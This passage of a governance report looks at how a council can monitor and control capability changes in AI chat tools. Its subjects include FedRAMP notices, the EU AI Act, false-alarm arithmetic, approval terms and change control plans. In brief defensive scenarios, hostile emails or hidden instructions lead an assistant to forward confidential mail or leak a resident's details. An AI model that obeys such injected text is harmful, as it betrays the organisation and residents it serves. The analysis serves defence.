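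Administrators can block only OpenClaw, and only on Windows devices the organisation manages. The page requires Microsoft's E5 licence and its security software on each device. It lists desktop apps and local agents, so it probably wouldn't show a colleague's use of a chatbot in a web browser.

The inventory is useful for finding unassessed tools but much less useful for detecting capability creep. It could show that 40 council computers run Claude Desktop, but not that the app gained a feature last week. A sudden rise in the data an app sends might be a clue, though it has many innocent explanations.

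### FedRAMP's change notices

FedRAMP, the US programme that certifies cloud services for federal agencies, has long made change control part of continuous monitoring. Its older process requires providers to document each significant change and analyse its effect on security, and many changes also need the government's permission. In February, FedRAMP's *Delivering Significant Change* (2026) announced that providers could choose to notify their customers instead of seeking permission. The full rules followed in June in FedRAMP's *Significant Change Notification* (2026).

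| Type of change | Example | Notice to customers |
|---|---|---|
| Routine recurring | Ordinary patches and fixes | None |
| Adaptive | Adding models to an approved AI service without exposing federal data to new services | Within 10 business days after the change |
| Transformative | A new AI capability that affects federal data in a different way | 30 and 10 business days before the change starts, and again after it is finished and after it is verified |

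A connector that lets a chat tool read and send an agency's mail would probably be classed as transformative, so the agency would get about six weeks' notice, roughly three times what OpenAI often gives its Enterprise customers. A new model would usually be classed as adaptive, so the agency might hear about it two weeks after the change, even though it would find a new model harder to detect than a new connector.

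The provider decides which type a change is, but must keep records of its reasoning for FedRAMP to inspect. Each notice must explain how the change affects customers and include the provider's impact analysis, in a form that both people and software can read. Providers may send notices of emergency changes after making them. The rules become mandatory for certified providers on 1 January 2027, with a grace period.

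Agencies get improvements sooner when providers can notify them of changes instead of asking permission, but this also shifts work to the agencies. An agency that doesn't read the notices is less protected than it was when the provider had to ask.

### Article 72 and NIST's report

The EU's AI Act also requires monitoring, but only for high-risk systems. According to the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 72*, providers must collect and analyse data on a system's performance throughout its lifetime to check that it still meets the Act's requirements. Where relevant, they must also analyse how it interacts with other AI systems, which could catch a problem like the one in Schnurr's hospital example. The Commission has until 2 September 2027 to publish guidance with a template for the monitoring plan.

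The AI Act Service Desk's *Article 26* also lists duties for organisations that use these systems, including monitoring the system's operation, keeping logs for at least six months and reporting risks and incidents. Like the other high-risk duties, these do not yet apply. Nannini and colleagues conclude that a high-risk agent can't currently comply with the Act if its behaviour drifts in ways that nobody can trace, so monitoring is a condition of using such an agent legally.

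None of this covers the council's low-risk chat tool, so the duty can't help the council notice that its classification has become wrong. The US rules on high-impact AI have the same limitation.

NIST's report, by Rao and colleagues, draws on three workshops and 87 papers to describe the state of the field, and sets no requirements. It sorts monitoring into six categories: functionality, operations, human factors, security, compliance and large-scale impacts. The functionality category covers capabilities and features, but its guiding question is whether the system still works as intended. A summariser that has gained a mail connector may summarise as well as before, so a council that checked only whether it worked as intended could easily miss the connector.

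The workshop participants said it was difficult to keep up with rapid vendor releases and to check that new features in existing AI products comply with policy before anyone uses them. They also asked how often to monitor, whether to do so on a schedule or in response to events, and when an AI feature in a commercial product is too small a change to need monitoring. The report leaves these questions open.

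### The arithmetic of false alarms

Suppose the council's 30 AI tools publish 6,000 release items a year, or 200 each, and 2 per cent of them change a capability. That makes 120 real changes and 5,880 other items. The council uses a filter that catches 90 per cent of the real changes and wrongly flags 5 per cent of the rest:

*120 × 0.9 + 5,880 × 0.05 = 108 + 294 = 402 alerts*

Of the 402 alerts, 108 (27 per cent) are real. The filter is fairly accurate, but real changes are so rare that its small error rate on everything else produces most of the alerts. Reducing false flags would raise the share of real alerts much more than improving the catch rate, which would hardly change it.

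| Real changes caught | Other items wrongly flagged | Alerts | Share that are real | Real changes missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 5% | 402 | 27% | 12 |
| 99% | 5% | 413 | 29% | 1 |
| 90% | 1% | 167 | 65% | 12 |

The original filter raises about eight alerts a week. At 15 minutes each, they would take about 100 hours a year, or 13 working days. That is manageable, but nearly three in four alerts are false, and a reviewer who gets used to this may start to skim. If the reviewer wrongly dismisses a fifth of the real alerts, the council acts on about 86 of the 120 changes, or 72 per cent instead of 90.

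Alert fatigue is therefore a serious objection, but the council could reduce it by watching only the tools that can reach private data, or by giving priority to items that would add a missing property under the Rule of Two. Labels from providers would help more, because if every provider marked its changes as FedRAMP requires, the council could skip the routine ones without guessing. It would then depend on the provider's judgement of what is routine.

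### Watching the staff

Monitoring an AI tool can also mean monitoring the people who use it. Prompts may reveal an employee's health worries or a complaint about a manager, and even a log without prompts shows who was working and when. Rao and colleagues report that workshop participants found it hard to make a system transparent without invading users' privacy.

The council can monitor most of the signals without this information. It can follow release notes, settings and connectors, and run tests from its own test account, without looking at anyone's work. It needs action logs to see how staff use a capability, but it can count types of action by department and open individual records only after an incident. For high-risk systems in the workplace, the AI Act requires employers to notify affected workers and their representatives, which is sensible for low-risk tools too.

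However, this privacy protection means that monitoring misses some uses. An HR colleague who pastes in CVs for ranking produces no new type of action, so only the prompts would reveal this use. A council that chooses not to read prompts has to find out by asking staff in the yearly review.

### What vendors don't disclose

A monitor that reads only release notes can't be more accurate or complete than the notes. Comparing settings and testing behaviour makes the council less dependent on the notes, but both methods still rely on the vendor's own screens. The vendor's terms may also restrict testing. Six of the nine providers in Abraham and Bucknall's sample restrict benchmarking, either explicitly or through clauses about competing products that could cover it. A vendor is unlikely to take action against a council for checking summaries of its own minutes, but the council should read the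 terms before it automates the tests.

Abraham and Bucknall propose legal protection for good-faith benchmarking and three triggers that would require providers to act. A large shift in capability would require a full re-evaluation. Measurable drift in behaviour would require updated documentation. A change to a component, such as the standing instructions, a safety filter or the tools a model can use, would require a logged disclosure within a fixed period. The third trigger would be the most useful to the council because it would cover many changes that reach a chat tool without a new model. The thresholds are illustrative, and no regulator has adopted the scheme.

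Better disclosure is technically possible. Replicate, a hosting company, identifies each version of a model by a code calculated from its contents, so customers can check that the current version is identical to the one they tested.

### Alerts that come too late

Many signals appear only once a capability is live. If a hostile email makes the assistant forward an unreleased announcement on the connector's first day, a settings comparison that night can only shorten the council's investigation. Monitoring is better suited to harms that build up over weeks, such as staff gradually connecting more mailboxes.

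Release notes and FedRAMP's notices for transformative changes come in advance, and an administrator who has explicitly switched off unreviewed features has usually prevented the change from taking effect. In that case, a late alert only delays the review. For other changes, a delay of a day or a week is still far shorter than the six months that a change waits on average under yearly review.

### Reviewing and monitoring compared

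The table uses the council's 30 tools, with short yearly reviews of between half a day and a day each.

| | Periodic review | Continuous monitoring |
|---|---|---|
| Delay | Six months on average, a year at most for a change that the review notices | From weeks before launch to several days after; no limit for a change that the signals miss |
| Depth | The whole tool, including contracts, data retention and uses | One change at a time, often from a single line of text |
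| Cost | 15 to 30 working days a year | About 13 working days a year for 402 alerts, plus setting up and maintaining the system |
| Changes it catches | Accumulated small changes, unreported uses, new subcontractors, and risks that the first assessment missed | New features, settings and connectors, and some unannounced changes in behaviour |
| Accountability | A named manager signs and dates a decision | Often unclear, unless someone has to record a decision on each alert |

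Some workshop participants asked NIST how monitoring differs from an audit. One difference is that monitoring compares the tool with a baseline, so it can't detect a problem that was already there when the baseline was set. For example, Microsoft's long retention of Copilot usage data, one of the two medium risks in the Dutch assessments, was already in place when the comparison began, so monitoring would not have flagged it. Reviewers found it because they asked whether the tool was acceptable.

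A monitor that followed Microsoft's list of subcontractors could have reported Anthropic's addition in January 2026, about four months before the next Dutch assessment of Copilot came out. But it couldn't have judged whether Dutch schools should accept the change, which depended on contracts, data flows and each institution's precautions.

Monitoring also depends on the review for its baseline. Most published approval records list no features or connectors. With such a record, an administrator who gets an alert that web search is on can't tell whether anyone assessed it.

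Using both methods shortens the average wait. Suppose the council assesses each real alert within a week and leaves the 10 per cent of changes that its filter misses for the yearly review. The average wait is then 0.9 × 1 week + 0.1 × 26 weeks = 3.5 weeks, compared with 26 weeks under yearly review alone. The missed changes account for 2.6 of those 3.5 weeks, so the council would gain more from catching more changes or reviewing quarterly than from assessing alerts faster.

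Only the periodic review can show the council what share of changes its filter catches. In that review, a reviewer compares the whole tool with the approval record and counts the changes that never raised an alert.

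## What to do when a capability changes

Suppose the council learns that in two weeks its chat tool will be able to send mail from shared mailboxes. Someone has to decide whether the existing approval still covers the tool. If the decision will take longer than two weeks, the administrator should switch the feature off before it arrives, because it is harder to take away once staff rely on it.

### Three questions about the change

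The administrator can begin with the approval record and check whether the change alters what the tool can read, keep, change or send. The shared-mailbox feature does, since the tool could now write to residents in the council's name, but a new layout does not. For less obvious cases, there is a useful test in the Commission's draft guidance on the Cyber Resilience Act, which covers products with digital elements. As Schnurr explains in the CERRE paper, manufacturers would consider whether an update opens new ways to attack a product, or makes a known risk more likely or more serious. By that test, a replacement model can matter even if it has no new access, because it may follow hidden instructions more often than the old one.

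The administrator should also consider whether the change makes a new use likely. An HR colleague who used to paste in CVs could use a mail connector to give the tool access to the applications inbox and ask for a shortlist. Release notes don't cover such plans, so the administrator has to ask the departments that would get the feature.

The remaining question is whether the change removes a human check. This can happen even if nobody changes the relevant setting. OpenAI's *Admin controls, security, and compliance for plugins and apps* explains that an administrator's rules on when ChatGPT asks before using an app apply to conversations. Workspace agents follow rules that each agent's builder sets. If the council accepted the mail connector because staff confirm every email, that reasoning may no longer hold once the council enables workspace agents.

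### Choosing a response

| Response | When it fits | Example at the council |
|---|---|---|
| Accept | The answer to all three questions is no, or existing controls cover the change | A new export format |
| Keep off | Nobody needs the feature yet, or the review isn't finished | Sending from shared mailboxes, for now |
| Restrict by role or data | Only some staff need it, or some data is too sensitive | The events team gets the connector and HR doesn't |
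| Require confirmation | Mistakes are hard to undo and the user can judge each action | Replies to residents |
| Trial with a small group | The benefit or the error rate is unclear | Ten volunteers for six weeks |
| Move to a higher tier | The change brings a use that seriously affects people | Shortlisting applicants |
| Withdraw | No available control makes the tool acceptable | The vendor removes the off switch |

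The council can combine these, for instance by giving only the events team the connector, with confirmation. It should record the reason for each decision, including a decision to accept, so that the next reviewer can tell whether the reason still holds.

For many apps in ChatGPT, administrators can choose whether to enable all new actions, only new read actions, or none. Choosing none works as a capability-based trigger, because a new action stays off until someone reviews it. This choice doesn't affect actions that are already on, and some apps don't offer it. Enabling only new read actions can still be risky, because reading can supply the private data or hostile text that an attack needs.

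In October 2026, OpenAI made it easier to restrict ChatGPT's access to data by giving some Enterprise customers controls over what it can read in Google Drive, Teams and Outlook. For Outlook, administrators can exclude emails by sensitivity label, which only helps if staff label their emails.

A trial can uncover common problems but gives little evidence about rare ones. If ten volunteers each send 20 emails a week for six weeks, the council sees 1,200 emails. Even if none contains a serious mistake, the true rate could be as high as about 1 in 400. At that rate, 500 staff sending 10,000 such emails a week would send about 25 with serious mistakes. A trial also doesn't test for attacks, since nobody may try one in those six weeks.

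To withdraw a connector, the administrator has to disconnect the accounts, cancel the consent in Microsoft's own system, and check what the tool's memory has kept. OpenAI's *Managing app permissions in ChatGPT* warns that changing a permission does not disconnect the app or revoke the access the mail provider has granted.

### Confirmation before consequential actions

ChatGPT's app permissions determine when the tool asks before using a connected app.

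| Setting | Reads without asking | Makes changes without asking |
|---|---|---|
| Always ask | No | No |
| Allow read actions | Yes | No |
| Allow low-risk actions | If the action is low-risk | If the action is low-risk |
| Allow all actions | Yes | Yes |

"Allow low-risk actions" applies unless an account, workspace or app policy overrides it. The standard workspace-wide menu doesn't offer "Allow all actions", but an administrator may find it for an individual app. OpenAI says more review may be needed for actions such as sending a message, deleting a file, changing who has access to something, making a purchase, or sharing health or financial details.

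When ChatGPT needs approval, it shows a card naming the app and the proposed action, which the user can allow or decline. Depending on the account, the card may also let the user approve future low-risk actions. Employees in managed workspaces can't permanently approve all actions. ChatGPT may also refuse a sensitive request instead of asking for approval.

Suppose the events officer's assistant takes 40 actions a day: 30 reads, 8 small edits to files and 2 emails to residents. "Always ask" would produce 40 prompts, "Allow read actions" 10, and "Allow low-risk actions" perhaps 2. The officer is far more likely to read 2 prompts carefully than 40. But with "Allow low-risk actions" the council depends on OpenAI's judgement of risk, whereas it can check for itself whether an action reads or changes something. "Allow read actions" is the better starting setting for a new mail connector, and the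 council could relax it after a trial.

A confirmation prompt covers only the actions that trigger it. For example, asking the user to confirm each email won't stop a hidden instruction from making the tool put a resident's details into a web address.

### Predetermined change control plans

The council could avoid some of these decisions by agreeing in advance which changes are acceptable and what tests they must pass. Medical device regulators already do this. In the US, a manufacturer must generally apply to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) again before making a change that could significantly affect a device's safety or effectiveness. This is slow for AI software, which manufacturers improve by retraining. Under FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024), a manufacturer can submit a plan for future changes along with the device. If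 FDA authorises both, the manufacturer can make the planned changes without applying again. The guidance is not binding, and a new edition issued in August 2025 keeps the plan's three-part structure.

The description of modifications lists each planned change. FDA wants a limited number of specific changes that the manufacturer can test. Suitable changes include better accuracy from retraining, support for another make of scanner, or use in a particular subgroup of the patients the device already serves. The manufacturer must say whether software or people will make the change, whether every device will get the same version, and how often updates will come. For automatic updates, the agency suggests limiting how far the software may change.

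The modification protocol sets out how the manufacturer will make and test each change. It covers the data, retraining, performance tests and update procedure, including how the manufacturer will tell users. The manufacturer sets the pass criteria beforehand and keeps the test data separate from the training data. It compares the new version with both the previous version and the original, so that a series of small declines does not go unnoticed.

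The impact assessment weighs the benefits and risks of the planned changes and explains how the tests will keep the device safe.

Every change made under the plan must keep the device within its intended use, because the FDA doubts it could judge most new uses ahead of time. Changing the plan itself generally requires a new application. A manufacturer that departs from the plan can face seizure of the device or a court injunction. Manufacturers should also state in the labelling that the device has a plan and that updates may change its performance, inputs or use. Healthcare Dive reported that the FDA had already authorised plans through all three of its main routes to market.

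The EU counterpart is Article 43(4) of the AI Act, which applies to high-risk systems that continue to learn after release. A change is not a substantial modification if the provider determined it in advance, assessed it in the first conformity assessment and documented it. This exemption does not cover changes that go beyond the limits in the risk assessment.

A planned change can still disrupt other systems. In Schnurr's hospital example, one vendor's update was within its declared plan but could disrupt other vendors' systems. The plan covered only that vendor's product, not the hospital's combination of products.

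### What chat tools would need

Chat tools could use such plans only if several conditions were met, and most aren't today. The tool would need an assessed starting point with defined uses and features, which CERRE's Schnurr says general-purpose systems usually lack. The vendor would have to describe changes before building them, let customers test each change before release, and let them refuse any that failed. Someone would also need the power to enforce the plan, as the FDA can.

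When an administrator reviews the Microsoft permissions that ChatGPT requests, OpenAI marks some of the related actions as "Upcoming", meaning they don't work yet. This gives a council some early warning, but if the council approves the permission at that point, it grants access for a feature that nobody can test yet.

A council can write a modest plan without the vendor. For example, it can expect the tool's model to be replaced, though it often can't prevent this. The plan could require a test of the new model on 50 sets of old minutes, each containing a resident's objection, with a pass mark of 45 summaries that mention the objection. If each result is independent, a model that includes objections 95 per cent of the time would pass about 96 times in 100, and one that does so 80 per cent of the time would pass about 5 times in 100. Staff would keep using the tool after a pass, but after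 a failure they would stop using it for minutes until someone had looked into the problem. The plan shouldn't pre-approve anything that lets the tool read, keep, change or send more, because the risk of a new connector depends on what else the tool can do when the connector is added.

### Notice and opt-out terms

A council can also negotiate what happens when the vendor adds a feature. A lasting right to refuse the feature helps more than long notice. If a review takes six weeks and the vendor gives two weeks' notice, the council can still finish in time as long as the feature stays off until it decides. Without that right, the council learns only when the risk will arrive, even with three months' notice.

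OpenAI can give customers more time than it usually does for new features. On 11 September 2026 it announced that it would retire custom GPTs, the tailored versions of ChatGPT that customers build, on 11 December. Customers with an approved deferral have until 11 February 2027. Customers therefore get three to five months, compared with the two-week preview for Work. Removing a feature breaks things customers have built, so they notice and complain, but a new feature can add risk without anyone complaining.

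A council could ask for these terms:

- written notice to a named person, at least 30 days before any feature lets the tool read, keep, change or send more
- such features stay off until the customer enables them
- refusing a feature doesn't affect existing features, security fixes or price
- the customer may leave with a refund if the vendor removes an off switch or can't keep the feature off

A single council has little chance of changing a large vendor's standard contract. Councils that buy jointly have a better chance, as the Dutch institutions' negotiations with Microsoft over Copilot suggest.

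### Approvals that expire

An organisation can also set approvals to expire unless renewed. *AI Deployment Authorisation* (Saparning, 2026) proposes this for high-risk AI. An authority would score a particular deployment from 0 to 100 on risk, alignment with human goals and rules, effects on third parties, human control and auditability. If every score met the threshold for that country and field, the authority would issue a digitally signed certificate with an expiry date and any conditions. It could suspend or revoke the certificate after a serious incident, model drift or a change in the law. Insurers and buyers could check the certificate's status by computer.

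The proposal is untested, and its scoring needs work. Saparning defines the risk score as expected harm but requires it to be at or above the threshold, so the rule works only if a high score means low risk. The idea of attaching conditions that a computer can check is more useful to a council. For example, the council could record that the approval holds while the mail connector is read-only, and check this by comparing settings every night.

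Automatic suspension would disrupt work if it relied on weak signals. The release-note filter in the earlier calculation raised 294 false alerts a year, so suspending a tool at each alert would cause nearly six needless suspensions a week. It is better to suspend only the new feature, and only when the settings confirm that it is on. An expiry date is simpler, but it needs a reminder and a short grace period so that staff don't lose a useful tool because a manager is away.

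### The cost of saying no

Blocking a feature until it is reviewed can waste more time than the review takes. If the feature would save 200 employees ten minutes each per week, a six-week delay loses 200 hours of work. The reviewer might need only a day, so it is usually worth doing the review soon. This estimate assumes that the feature saves time, which a trial could check.

Security fixes and new features can come in the same update. OpenAI separated them in July 2026 by putting Work and Codex into a new desktop app and continuing to send security patches to the old one, now called ChatGPT Classic. If a vendor doesn't separate them, a council that declines an update to avoid a new agent may leave a known security flaw open. The council should normally install the update and block the agent through settings or permissions.

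The evidence is weak that refusing a capability will push staff to unapproved tools, which is a common argument against refusal. The high estimates of unapproved use in the Australian interviews were senior employees' impressions, not measurements. The one organisation that reported none had blocked the tools early, which is evidence against the argument, though the organisation may not have known about unapproved use. The interviews also don't compare use before and after a refusal, and they mostly concern public chatbots, whereas someone who loses one feature of an approved tool still has the rest of it.

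The argument could still be right. Refusal increases the total risk if

*share of would-be users who go elsewhere > risk per user of the approved feature ÷ risk per user of the unapproved tool*

If an unapproved tool is five times as risky as the approved one, refusing a new capability increases overall risk once more than one in five users switch to the unapproved tool. A council could estimate that share by comparing traffic to unapproved AI services in the month before and the month after a refusal, although this would miss use on personal phones. The council can reduce the share by explaining the refusal and saying when it will reconsider.

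### Microsoft's permissive alternative

Microsoft lets its employees build simple agents without asking first. Its IT organisation, Microsoft Digital, reviews an agent according to how the employee built it, what it can do and how widely others can use it.

Microsoft employees need no review for agents that only answer questions from documents and are built in SharePoint, the company's document-sharing system, or in the basic builder of Copilot Studio, its tool for making agents. The IT organisation takes such an agent down if someone asks. Employees can also build agents that take actions, but can share them with at most ten people. To publish one in the company catalogue, they need reviews of security, privacy, accessibility and responsible AI. Microsoft deletes personal agents when their owner leaves. Teams must periodically confirm that they still need their agents and take responsibility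 for them, much as they would renew an expiring approval.

This approach saves reviewers' time for agents that could affect many people and gives employees less reason to experiment elsewhere. However, Microsoft sells the tools it describes and gives no figures on how many agents caused problems or how many employees still used outside products. It also has specialist staff and data controls that a small council may lack.

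Some agents that skip review may not be as simple as they sound. Those made with the basic Copilot Studio builder can use internal documents and external websites, and can run code. Under Meta's Rule of Two, such an agent already has untrustworthy inputs and private data, so any way to send information out would give it all three properties that the rule warns against combining. The exemption depends on what the builder can do now. If Microsoft added a mail-sending feature to the builder, employees could give it to agents that nobody had reviewed, unless the IT organisation changed the exemption at the same time.
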